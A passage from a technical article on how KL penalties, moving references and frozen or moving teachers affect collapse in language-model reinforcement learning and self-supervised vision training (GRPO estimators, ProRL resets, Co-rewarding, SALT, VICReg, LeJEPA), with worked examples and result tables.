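| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | +0.55 | −0.02 | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | +0.40 | −0.09 | Stable, lower accuracy |
| k3 in the reward | +0.15 | +0.07 | Full or partial breakdown |

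With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient always averages zero, so it has the same average effect as no penalty but adds noise.

With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy in the wrong direction at 99%. The policy then gives "0" only 1% of the time, so $\rho$ for "0" is 10 and k3 is about 6.7, while k3 for "12" is only 0.004. The software subtracts a large penalty from the reward for "0", even though the policy already gives that answer too rarely. This makes "0" rarer still, which raises its penalty further. Longer training makes the problem worse, because the penalty meant to prevent collapse is driving the policy toward a single answer.

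GRPO normally uses k3 in the loss. On average, k3's gradient there is that of a forward KL penalty at each token, which confirms the suspicion GX-Chen and colleagues reported. It isn't exactly the gradient of the forward KL over whole responses, because the preceding tokens come from the policy rather than the reference. For a single answer, k2 in the loss has the correct gradient. But when k2 is computed token by token in a long response, its gradient leaves out each token's effect on later penalties, as the planning study's penalty did.

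Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with the starting model as the frozen reference and betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every beta except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at a beta of 1. The paper's statements about Qwen at 0.1 are contradictory. With k3 in the reward, training broke down fully or partly at every beta on both models.

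Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. After 250 steps at a beta of 0.05, Qwen's test accuracy was on average 6.2% higher in relative terms, and 19.1% higher on questions about physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. Llama's gain was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than on the science questions (3.7%). In both versions, a larger beta lowered accuracy.

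A further test shows that an incorrect gradient caused the breakdown when k3 was used only in the reward. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the formula, so the gradient is correct. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at a beta of 0.1, training did not break down, and the model did better than with k3 in the loss alone.

The failed runs missed the stated optimum because their updates did not follow the gradient of the stated objective. Shah and colleagues add that such updates may not be the gradient of any function, in which case training is not guaranteed to be stable near a good solution. The stop-gradient updates of BYOL and SimSiam have the same property. If code treats the sampling or the penalty as a constant when computing gradients, protection from collapse can therefore come to depend on the training dynamics instead of the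 optimum.

Shah and colleagues' runs were short, so "stable" here means stable for 250 steps. Lu and colleagues' baselines lasted 400 to 1,500 steps before breaking down. Shah and colleagues also didn't measure how close each policy came to the optimum, and they note that the entropies and forward divergences they did measure don't explain the difference in accuracy.

The estimators also weaken Huang and colleagues' explanation. They attribute the failure to the usual direction of the KL penalty, which doesn't discourage a policy from dropping solutions. But their main experiments used k3 in the loss, and its average gradient does discourage this. They saw the same pattern with k2, which follows the usual direction. Since the failure appeared with both directions, the direction alone probably isn't the cause.

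Large training systems often save time by generating responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. None of the penalties Shah and colleagues studied has a correct gradient in this setting, but some still helped. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on arithmetic puzzles for up to 350 steps, with a beta of 0.005 and responses from copies 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Where training was unstable without a penalty, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized it. The penalty can therefore do more than imitate early stopping, at least when outdated samples cause the instability. In their test on code reasoning with up-to-date samples, training without a penalty worked best.

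### Solutions the policy no longer samples

A gradient that is correct on average can still be useless over a limited number of samples. Suppose the reference uses a particular method in 10% of its solutions, and the policy now uses it in one of 10,000. With k3 in the loss, the average gradient pushes the policy strongly back toward that method, but over 99.9% of that average comes from the rare samples that use it. If training draws a group of eight responses to each question, about one group in 1,250 will include such a sample. In the other groups, the push is about ten thousand times weaker than the average.

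With k1 in the reward, the other groups contribute no gradient. All eight responses in each of them use the common method, so they all have the same penalty, and the software compares each response only with the others in its group. A policy can therefore stay concentrated for a very long time even though the exact gradient would restore the lost method. In a real model, shared weights might bring the method back indirectly or make it disappear faster.

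Training fails to reach the optimum in this case, and more steps help only in proportion to the number of rare samples they produce. A larger beta increases the push when such a sample appears, but doesn't make it appear more often. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position could avoid the problem for single tokens. But the text before that position would still come from the policy, so the penalty would still miss methods that begin with a different step.

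ARMOR, a method from Huang and colleagues, adds one correct response from the frozen reference to each group of the policy's responses, so solution methods that the policy has dropped can still appear in the training data. Rewarding that response makes the policy more likely to use its solution method. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ARMOR stopped the decline in performance on AIME 2024 that KL penalties of up to 0.1 had only delayed. They found that the added responses had to be correct, because incorrect ones pushed the policy away from the reference and made training less stable.

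## What happens when a language model's reference or teacher is allowed to move?

The guarantees of a KL-regularized optimum require a fixed reference. Some training methods deliberately move the reference, because a policy held close to its starting model may stop improving. They periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, or update it as a moving average of the policy. The KL penalty then measures only how far the policy has moved recently, and nothing in the objective limits how far it moves in total.

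### What repeated resets add up to

Suppose the reward is fixed and training finds the exact optimum for the starting reference $\pi_0$. That optimum becomes the new reference, training finds the next optimum, and so on. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales them, so after $n$ rounds

$$\pi_n(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum of a single round with beta divided by $n$. With a reward between 0 and 1, one round can change a response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, but $n$ rounds can change it by a factor of up to $e^{n/\beta}$. The limit on the KL divergence from the starting model likewise grows from $1/\beta$ to $n/\beta$, so limiting each round doesn't limit the total departure as rounds accumulate. Doubling beta doubles the number of rounds needed to reach the same policy but doesn't change where training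 ends.

In the earlier one-in-a-million example, a degenerate answer earned a reward of 1 and a good answer earned 0.6. A beta of 0.1 kept the degenerate answer rare when the reference was frozen, but if the reference is reset each round, the degenerate answer takes over by the fourth round.

| Rounds at a beta of 0.1 | Equivalent beta for one round | Degenerate answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
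| 1 | 0.1 | 0.009% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 0.033 | 21% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

At a beta of 1, the degenerate answer overtakes the good one in round 34.

If the reward is always right, the lost limit does no harm. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly half the time, and the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others. At a beta of 1, accuracy is 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. The policies approach the filtered model described earlier, so their KL divergence from the starting model stays below 0.69 after any number of rounds.

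A reward for agreement is more dangerous. In the earlier two-answer illustration, the reward for an answer is the current policy's probability of giving that answer. With a frozen reference that splits 51:49 and a beta of 1, the policy settles at 52:48. If the policy from each round becomes the next round's reference, the leading answer reaches 65% after four rounds, 86% after six and 99% after nine. A penalty strong enough to prevent mode collapse under a frozen reference therefore only delays it when the reference moves.

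Resets also make mistakes permanent. Suppose two solutions earn the same reward, but training errors in each round leave the odds of the second at 90% of their correct value. With a frozen reference, the penalty keeps pulling the odds back toward their original value. With resets, the errors multiply, and after 20 rounds the odds are 12% of their original value. The penalty then makes it harder for the model to recover the second solution, because the new reference rarely produces it.

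### The case for resetting

ProRL, a 2025 method from Liu and colleagues for prolonged reinforcement learning, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. It also clears the optimizer's state, which includes running averages of past gradients. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later expanded to cover ProRL, these resets address a stall that occurs after a few hundred steps of training against a verifier, because the accumulated divergence from a frozen reference comes to dominate the objective.

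*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes two failures of this kind in long training. When one run continued with unchanged settings, its validation score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other cases, progress levelled off and the KL divergence spiked. Resetting both the reference and the optimizer state restored stability and allowed further progress. Since both were reset together, the result doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

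The optimum alone does not explain the stall. For a question that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts, always answering correctly requires a divergence of only $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. At a beta of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.007, far smaller than the reward of 1. If the penalty dominates, the policy has probably moved much further than the reward required, for example by changing its style or dropping some of its methods. A reset removes the penalty for this extra movement but does not reverse it.

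The *ARMOR* experiments by Huang, Wu and colleagues, described earlier, included something close to a single reset, to a checkpoint from just before the decline. At betas of up to 0.1, this delayed the decline somewhat but didn't remove its cause.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for repeated resets. It defines a policy's coverage by the number of samples the policy needs, on average, to produce a best response. In one problem the paper constructs, the starting model needs at most six. Ordinary policy-gradient training on this problem, even with exact gradients, raises the average reward at every step while making the best response extremely rare. Before the reward settles within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, the number of samples the policy needs has grown exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

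A KL penalty to the starting model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back noticeably only after coverage has become very poor.

As a simpler example, suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, and a second-best response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. The remaining 40% is spread over a huge number of responses with no reward. The push on each response is its probability times its advantage, as in Sinha and colleagues' equation. This is 0.05 for the best response and 0.15 for the second-best. With small steps and no penalty, the second-best response gains probability and the best one falls to about 0.06%, while the average reward rises from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The best response then recovers slowly, because a rare response gets only a small push.

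Exactly solved rounds avoid this loss. Write $s = n/\beta$ and treat it as continuous. The $n$-round formula then gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log \pi_s(y) = r(y) - \text{average reward}.$$

A response with the highest reward is never below the average, so its probability never falls. In the example, the best response's probability rises from 10% to 15% after one round at a beta of 1, and to 60% after ten. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate versions also work for a simplified policy in which training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. In a simulation with a reset every 100 steps, coverage kept improving and the reward rose faster than without resets. Their failure case is a worst case, so we can't infer from it how often real training loses coverage this way.

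The same equation explains why the degenerate answer took over in the table of rounds. That answer had the highest reward, so its probability rose in every round. Resets preserve access to the answer with the highest reward, even when the reward is wrong to rank it first.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found that resets improved results on a summarization task with an imperfect, learned reward model. They attribute this to resets leading training to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. If the true reward varies smoothly, a sharp peak in a learned reward is more likely to be an error.

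Their proof assumes continuous actions, but a language model's tokens are discrete. They also note that the proof doesn't exclude regions where the reward is flat but wrong. Collapse under a majority vote puts the model in such a region. When every sample ends in the same answer, small changes to the weights leave the reward at 1, so a preference for flatness gives no protection.

### An anchor that follows at a distance

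A moving average replaces occasional resets with many small updates. Deep Q-learning, a method for learning to act that became well known in 2015, takes its training targets from a slowly updated copy of the network, and BYOL does something similar. In 2024, TR-DPO (Gorbatovski and colleagues) and WARP (Ramé and colleagues) used a moving average as the reference when training language models on human preferences. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) used such a reference for reasoning and web-search tasks and worked out how it behaves.

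Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\xi$ the anchor's. The anchor follows the same update rule as BYOL's target, and $\eta$ is the fraction of its old weights that it keeps at each step. (Earlier, $\eta$ stood for weight decay.) The lag $\delta = \theta - \xi$ is the distance between the two. For nearby policies, the KL divergence along one direction is about $\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in that direction. With learning rate $\alpha$ and reward gradient $g$, a step moves the policy by $\alpha(g - \beta\lambda\delta)$, and the lag follows

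$$\delta_{t+1} = (\eta - \alpha\beta\lambda)\,\delta_t + \alpha g.$$

If the gradient stays the same, the lag settles at

$$\delta_* = \frac{\alpha g}{(1-\eta) + \alpha\beta\lambda}.$$

With a frozen anchor, $\eta$ is 1 and the lag settles at $g/(\beta\lambda)$. The penalty then exactly cancels the reward gradient, and the policy stops. With a moving anchor, substituting $\delta_*$ into the policy's step gives a constant speed of

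$$\alpha g\;\frac{1-\eta}{(1-\eta)+\alpha\beta\lambda}.$$

The first factor is the speed without a penalty, so the penalty slows the policy but never stops it. If $\eta = 0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda = 0.01$, the policy moves at half its unpenalized speed. After 10,000 steps it has moved about as far as it would in 5,000 unpenalized steps. A frozen anchor with the same penalty would have stopped it at a distance of 100 unpenalized steps. The lag that determines the penalty stays at 50 unpenalized steps, so the measured divergence can be low even when the policy is far from its starting model.

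Too large a learning rate or penalty makes the lag unstable. Each step multiplies any disturbance in the lag by $\eta - \alpha\beta\lambda$, so disturbances die out only if

$$\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max} < 1 + \eta,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ belongs to the most sensitive direction. With $\eta = 0.99$, disturbances fade smoothly when $\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}$ is below 0.99. Between 0.99 and 1.99 they fade while changing sign at every step, and above 1.99 they grow. This condition keeps the policy close to its anchor, but it doesn't keep either of them close to the starting model.

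The derivation assumes that the lag is small and that the gradient and the sensitivities change very slowly. In a real run with a bounded reward, the gradient shrinks as the policy nears the maximum, so the drift eventually ends, but at a point determined by the reward and no longer by the anchor. The equations also describe plain gradient steps, whereas Zhang and Ba used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so we can't work out the actual slowdown from their settings.

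### What the moving anchor changed in training

Besides moving the anchor in GRPO, Zhang and Ba computed the KL divergence exactly over the most likely tokens and estimated the rest from a sample. Their main results reflect both changes. With a small Qwen model that learned to use a search engine, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. A separate test shows that moving the anchor accounts for less than a third of that gain.

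| Training method | HotpotQA | Average over seven question sets |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a fixed anchor | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving anchor | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| Moving anchor and new KL estimator (forward KL) | 45.8% | 42.3% |

The mathematics results are harder to attribute, because the paper's abstract credits both changes together while its experiments section credits the moving anchor. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9% on the competition problems in OlympiadBench, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. Its average over six sets rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts also improved over GRPO, so the moving anchor didn't sacrifice variety for single-attempt accuracy, at least in this comparison.

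A moving anchor isn't enough by itself. On the search task, WARP averaged only 10.6%, far below ordinary GRPO. Zhang and Ba attribute this to its penalty, which covers whole responses and so penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token. They recommend a separate penalty at each token, even though the whole-response version matches the stated objective more closely. With a frozen reference, however, Shah and colleagues got the highest accuracy from a whole-response penalty. The two studies used different tasks, models and anchors, so their results don't show which penalty is better.

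Zhang and Ba used a beta of 0.001, at which even a frozen reference hardly limits the policy, so letting the reference move loosened the constraint only slightly. They still found that a small penalty was necessary to keep training from breaking down when they updated all the weights. At this strength, the penalty seems to help by restraining sudden changes, so the protection comes from the training dynamics whether or not the reference moves.

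### A teacher that moves with its student

In label-free training, a moving copy of the policy can also supply the reward. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took this idea from BYOL and related image methods. In one version, a teacher model answers each question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The policy, or student, earns a reward for matching that label. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and the teacher is also the reference for the KL penalty.

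Labels from a frozen teacher would protect against collapse just as a fixed reward does. But collapse becomes optimal again when the teacher can move. If teacher and student both answer "0" to everything, the student gets full reward and the divergence between them is zero. As in BYOL, only the training dynamics keep them from reaching that solution.

Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the labels during training. It stayed nearly flat with a frozen teacher and rose steadily with a moving one. When the labels came from ordinary majority voting by the current policy, their accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed to almost zero, as the policy settled on consistent but wrong answers. The table shows the students' accuracy after training on about 14,000 mathematics problems.

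| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 49.8% | 78.6% |
| Frozen teacher | 78.0% | 88.4% | 45.0% | 76.7% |
| Current policy (majority vote) | 78.6% | 91.7% | 42.8% | 71.0% |
| Correct answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 49.4% | 78.2% |

The majority-vote scores are far too high for a collapsed model, so they probably come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. Freezing the teacher also froze the KL reference, so the comparison changes both the labels and the reference. The labels are more likely to have caused the difference, because the KL penalty has a weight (beta) of only 0.001.

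Training with the moving teacher damaged other abilities no more than training with the frozen one. Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 57.3% before training to 51.9% with the moving teacher and 51.3% with the frozen one. Training on correct answers also lowered it, to 53.1%.

Labels can improve only because the model uses the same weights for every question. If each question had its own weights, training would only reinforce the teacher's first majority answer. With shared weights, practice on some questions improves the reasoning on others, so the majority answer to a question can change from wrong to right. But a habit of answering "0" also spreads through shared weights, so a moving teacher's labels can pick up both improvements and degenerate habits.

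A lagging teacher slows this feedback but doesn't stop it. As a rough illustration, suppose a shared bias toward "0" would grow by 5% per step if the current policy supplied the labels, doubling about every 14 steps. If a lagging teacher supplies them instead, the student's bias grows each step by 5% of the teacher's bias, while the teacher closes a fraction $\epsilon$ of its gap to the student. The growth rate $s$ then satisfies $s(s+\epsilon) = 0.05\,\epsilon$, which has a positive solution for every $\epsilon$ above zero. The bias doubles about every 39 steps with $\epsilon = 0.01$, and about every 317 with $\epsilon = 0.0001$.

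Those two values match the start and end of Zhang and colleagues' schedule, in which the teacher moves 1% of the way toward the student per step at first and 0.01% at the end. The slowdown helps explain why training with a moving teacher can go longer without collapse than training with majority voting, and why a run of a few hundred steps might end before any collapse appears.

A second version of Co-rewarding is evidence that the delay matters. It has no lagging teacher and takes the label for each question from the current policy's answers to a reworded copy of the question. It stayed stable on one training set of 7,500 problems but collapsed on the larger set. The version with the lagging teacher stayed stable on both.

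### Were the runs long enough?

The Co-rewarding runs lasted between 100 and 330 steps, long enough for majority voting to collapse under the same settings, so the moving teacher's advantage is real over that period. The runs were too short to test what happens once the teacher retains almost nothing of the starting model. Under the published schedule, the starting model still makes up a little over a fifth of the teacher's weights after 300 steps, and the teacher has almost stopped moving by then. Rahman and colleagues saw majority voting collapse only after step 500 in their setup, so a later failure of the moving teacher is a realistic possibility.

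Zhang and Ba's anchor moves even more slowly. It closes 1% of the gap to the policy every ten steps, so about 1,000 steps have the effect of one full reset, if averaging weights acts roughly like averaging log-probabilities. Their tasks, like the problems used in ProRL, have known answers. Even a very long run with an accurate reward would not show that the optimum no longer limits drift from the starting model, because the best policy stays close to that model anyway. Such a run can only reveal errors that build up from one reference to the next, such as solutions that disappear and never return.

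Losing this limit matters most when the reward can favour a degenerate answer and beta is large enough that a frozen reference would have prevented it. Co-rewarding's reward can favour such an answer, but its beta of 0.001 is too small. A direct test would use a label-free reward and a much larger beta, and train once with a frozen reference and once with a moving one. Both runs would last several times as long as the moving reference takes to lose most of the starting model's share. If the Co-rewarding schedule were stretched over 3,000 steps, the starting model's share of the teacher would fall below one part in a million.

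## What happens when self-supervised learning uses a frozen target or a loss that excludes collapse?

Some language-model methods give up a frozen reference so that the policy can keep improving. Recent work on images and video has made the opposite change, either replacing the moving target of BYOL and its successors with a frozen one or adding a loss term that directly penalizes collapse. In both cases, a collapsed network no longer minimizes the loss, so the optimum itself protects against collapse.

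### A frozen teacher for video

V-JEPA hides most of a video clip and predicts embeddings of the hidden regions. A student encoder embeds the visible part. A predictor takes that embedding and the positions of the hidden regions, and is trained to match a teacher encoder's embeddings of those regions. The teacher is an EMA copy of the student with a stop-gradient on its output, so V-JEPA has the same collapsed solution as BYOL.

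Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking JEPA*, removed this solution with a method they call SALT, for Static-teacher Asymmetric Latent Training. It has two stages:

1. Train the teacher to fill in the missing pixels of clips, with about 90% of each clip hidden.
2. Freeze the teacher, then train a new student and predictor to match its embeddings of the hidden regions, using V-JEPA's loss.

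A constant encoder does badly in both stages. In the first, it can't reproduce the pixels of clips that differ. In the second, the targets differ between clips, and training the student doesn't change them. V-JEPA's loss is the average absolute error, so the best prediction that ignores the clip is the median target at each position. Suppose one coordinate of the teacher's embedding is 0 for half the clips and 1 for the other half. Any constant prediction between 0 and 1 has an average error of 0.5, while a student that predicts the right value for 90% of clips has an average error of 0.1. With a moving teacher, the student and teacher could both output 0 for every clip and have zero error.

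The argument that a frozen teacher rules out full collapse requires that the teacher's embeddings vary and that the visible part of a clip carries some information about the hidden part. Even then, freezing the teacher doesn't by itself rule out dimensional collapse, because the student only needs to keep information that predicts the teacher's embeddings. If those embeddings vary along just a few directions, the student can discard everything else and still reach the lowest loss.

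### SALT and V-JEPA at similar compute

To compare the methods, Li, Huang and colleagues retrained V-JEPA 2, a later version of V-JEPA with new settings, on the same 3.6 million clips as SALT. Both methods used the same 300-million-parameter transformer and the same total number of steps. In the runs below, 40,000 of SALT's steps went to training the teacher. Accuracy is the average over four classification tasks with the encoder frozen. Compute is in units of $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

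| Total steps | V-JEPA 2 compute | V-JEPA 2 accuracy | SALT compute | SALT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 0.95 | 74.4% | 0.60 | 77.0% |
| 160,000 | 1.26 | 74.9% | 0.84 | 77.6% |
| 240,000 | 1.90 | 74.6% | 1.31 | 78.2% |

The runs closest in compute are V-JEPA 2 at 160,000 steps and SALT at 240,000, and SALT leads by 3.3 points. The compute figures are rough estimates, and the paper lists the longest V-JEPA run as both 1.9 and 1.4. SALT still leads if 1.4 is right, because V-JEPA's accuracy hardly changed with the number of steps.

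This comparison holds the data and architecture fixed, but SALT's teacher differs from V-JEPA's both in being frozen and in having learned from pixels. Isolating the effect of freezing would require freezing V-JEPA's own teacher partway through training and continuing to train only the student. V-JEPA also didn't collapse in these runs, so the results don't show that collapse caused its lower accuracy.

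The choice of data matters too. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognizing motion, SALT reached 74.9% in a fuller evaluation, compared with 68.2% for the retrained V-JEPA 2. The published V-JEPA 2 model of the same size, which learned from about 22 million items and slightly larger frames, reached 73.7%, so most of the gap disappears when V-JEPA has its original data.

SALT scored lower than V-JEPA 2 on tests of intuitive physics, such as whether a model registers more surprise when an object vanishes. With the same data and training steps, SALT averaged 66.1% and V-JEPA 2 averaged 69.1%, though the gap was only half a point for a larger model. In a conference poster for *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that SALT did better in robot planning, with an 89% success rate for a billion-parameter SALT encoder and 66% for V-JEPA 2. The poster doesn't specify what data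 the V-JEPA encoders were trained on, so the kind of teacher may not be the only reason for the difference.

### How much the student depends on its teacher

A frozen target can't improve during training, so a poor teacher might hold the student back. Li, Huang and colleagues tested this by giving students of the same size different teachers. Each row below has 160,000 steps in total, and V-JEPA 2 reached 74.9% with the same number.

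| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (300 million parameters) | 72.5% | 77.4% |
| Larger (1.8 billion) | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| Smaller (86 million) | 67.4% | 76.5% |
| Trained only on ImageNet photographs | 59.8% | 74.9% |
| Trained with a causal mask | 49.5% | 73.7% |

Every student's average accuracy exceeded its teacher's, by between 2.4 and 24.2 points. The students' averages spanned only about 4 points, although the teachers' spanned almost 26. But the last two teachers were so weak that SALT lost its advantage over V-JEPA. A teacher can also still outperform its student on individual tasks. For example, the teacher trained on ImageNet scored 80.6% on that dataset, while its student scored 79.1%.

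A student can outperform its teacher because it is trained to infer the teacher's embeddings of hidden regions, rather than copy the teacher's embeddings of the regions it sees. The features that help with this may be more useful for classification than the targets. Li, Huang and colleagues say they can't fully explain what makes a good teacher. Neither the teacher's loss nor the number of directions in its embeddings predicted the student's accuracy.

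They also used a trained student as the frozen teacher for a second student. With 240,000 steps in total, the extra stage raised accuracy from 78.2% to 78.6% in one setting and from 77.9% to 78.5% in another. This resembles resetting a language model's reference once, and errors could likewise build up over many stages.

### VICReg puts the penalty in the loss

A method can also keep both encoders trainable and make collapse expensive. *VICReg* (2021) did this with three terms, whose initials give the method its name. The invariance term is the average squared difference between the embeddings of two views. The variance term, for each coordinate and each view, is

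$$\max(0,\; 1 - \text{standard deviation over the batch}).$$

The covariance term adds up the squared covariances between different coordinates. *VICRegL* (2022), a later extension, describes the method as avoiding collapse by design.

A constant encoder's output has no variation, so the variance penalty is almost at its maximum on every coordinate. The covariance term penalizes dimensional collapse. If one coordinate copies another, both can have a standard deviation of 1, but their covariance is then also 1.

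The one-number model from the BYOL discussion, with noise as strong as the signal, shows how this changes the optimum. Write $a$ for the standard deviation of the embedding, $\lambda$ for the weight of the invariance term and $\mu$ for the weight of the variance term. The mismatch between views is then $a^2$, and for $a \le 1$ the loss is

$$\lambda a^2 + 2\mu(1-a).$$

The minimum is at $a = \mu/\lambda$, or at 1 if $\mu$ is larger than $\lambda$. Collapse is never optimal for a positive $\mu$, although a small $\mu$ leaves little variation. For example, if $\lambda$ is four times $\mu$, the best standard deviation is 0.25. Avoiding collapse this way requires no stop-gradient or predictor. Without the variance term, full gradients shrank the encoder to zero.

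Variances and covariances don't determine the whole distribution, however. Suppose the first coordinate is a standard Gaussian and the second is the first multiplied by a random sign. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are zero. Yet all the embeddings lie on two crossed lines, and the two coordinates always have the same magnitude.

### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

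Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, use this crossed distribution to argue for constraining the whole shape of the embeddings. Their loss pulls the embeddings of an image's views together and pushes the embeddings of all images toward an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. The second term, SIGReg, projects a batch of $N$ embeddings $z_n$ onto a random direction $u$ and compares the result with a standard Gaussian:

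$$T(u) = N\int \left|\frac1N\sum_n e^{it\,u\cdot z_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt.$$

The sum is the characteristic function of the projected batch, which determines its whole distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. The weight $w(t)$ limits the influence of large $t$. SIGReg averages $T$ over many directions, typically about a thousand, and draws new ones at every step. If every projection of a distribution is a standard Gaussian, the distribution itself must be an isotropic Gaussian. The crossed lines fail this test when projected onto the diagonal, because half the projections are zero.

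We calculate that the loss excludes full collapse by a wide margin. For a batch of 256 and the weight in the published code, SIGReg is about 105 if every embedding is zero and about 1.06 for true Gaussian samples. With SIGReg's recommended weight of 0.05, the total loss is about 5.2 for the collapsed encoder but only about 1.2 for an encoder with Gaussian embeddings, even if its embeddings of different views are completely unrelated.

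The Gaussian was chosen because of a theorem about predictors that later use the embeddings. Suppose a linear model learns a task from two coordinates with a total variance of 2. The variance of its estimated coefficients is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the coordinates' variances, which is 2 if the variances are 1 and 1, and about 5.6 if they are 1.8 and 0.2. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem covers nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors. They prove that among smooth distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimizes the leading distribution-dependent part of the average squared bias or, for kernels, a bound on that part.

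The nearest-neighbour proof assumes a small neighbourhood, test points from the same distribution as the training points, and a target function whose slope has no preferred direction. The kernel result concerns the worst case over a class of smooth tasks. So the theorem suits a designer who knows nothing about future tasks. It compares distributions of embeddings but does not specify which image features the coordinates should record, which depends on the term that matches views.

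Balestriero and LeCun found that LeJEPA didn't collapse without a stop-gradient, predictor or EMA teacher, which is direct evidence that its loss is enough to prevent collapse in practice. Averaging the encoder's weights over time gave transformers a small gain in accuracy, so an EMA can still be useful when it isn't needed to prevent collapse. About 50 architectures reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the full dataset, a transformer with 300 million parameters reached 77.1% and a larger convolutional network reached 78.5%.

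Comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret because the models differ in size, image views and training length as well as in their protection against collapse. On eight transfer datasets, the LeJEPA transformer averaged 79.5% after 100 epochs. I-JEPA, an image method with an EMA teacher, averaged 78.5% with twice the parameters and three times the epochs, and an improved version of I-JEPA averaged 80.7%.

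A fixed target also makes the loss a better predictor of accuracy. In LeJEPA, the rank correlation between training loss and accuracy was about 85%. For SALT students with the same teacher, a linear fit to the loss explained 95% of the variation in accuracy. SimSiam's loss could keep falling while its accuracy dropped.

### Does SIGReg prevent dimensional collapse?

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They confined batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates to a 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted the embeddings to minimize SIGReg. A standard statistical test based on SIGReg did not distinguish any of these batches from Gaussian samples. When the subspace had only 32 dimensions, the test still missed 90% of the batches. Adding projections did not improve detection, but with a batch of 1,024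 the test detected the 48-dimensional case.

Sampling noise explains the failure. In a batch of $N$ true Gaussian samples, the measured variance of a projection fluctuates by chance, and these fluctuations have a variance of about $2/N$. If only $r$ of $d$ dimensions are in use, the projections' true variances differ between directions, with a variance of

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

For $d=64$ and $r=48$, this is 0.010. The chance fluctuation is 0.008 for a batch of 256 and 0.002 for a batch of 1,024.

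The experiment is a harsher test than real training, because an encoder can't tailor its embeddings to each random batch. Das and Chaudhari also prove that the expected value of SIGReg is higher for Gaussian embeddings with missing dimensions, so the optimum still excludes partial collapse. But the increase is much smaller than for full collapse, and the pressure to match views can outweigh it. In LeJEPA models they trained, the effective number of dimensions stayed well below the full number throughout training.

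Their second objection is that the target, an isotropic Gaussian, is wrong. Real tasks have structure, so they may benefit from embeddings that vary more in some directions than in others. The two terms of the loss also conflict. If the embeddings of an image's views differ, shrinking them reduces the mismatch, so ambiguous images end up with shorter vectors, but in an isotropic Gaussian, length is independent of direction. As a result, accuracy depends on SIGReg's weight, and they found differences of up to 7.7 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

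PolarReg, a proposed replacement for SIGReg, matches the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them to those of a Gaussian but lets length depend on direction. On ImageNet-100, with the same network and 100 epochs, PolarReg reached 82.4% and SIGReg 78.9%. PolarReg's code uses a stop-gradient only for convenience in computing a step. Close to the target, its gradient matches that of an ordinary loss that penalizes collapse, so the protection still comes from the optimum.

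Das and Chaudhari also list ImageNet results for methods with EMA teachers. All the models below are transformers of the same size. VISReg is another variant of LeJEPA, and iBOT extends DINO by predicting hidden patches.

| Method | Protection | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Mainly dynamics (EMA teacher) | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | Mainly dynamics (EMA teacher) | 400 | 79.8% |
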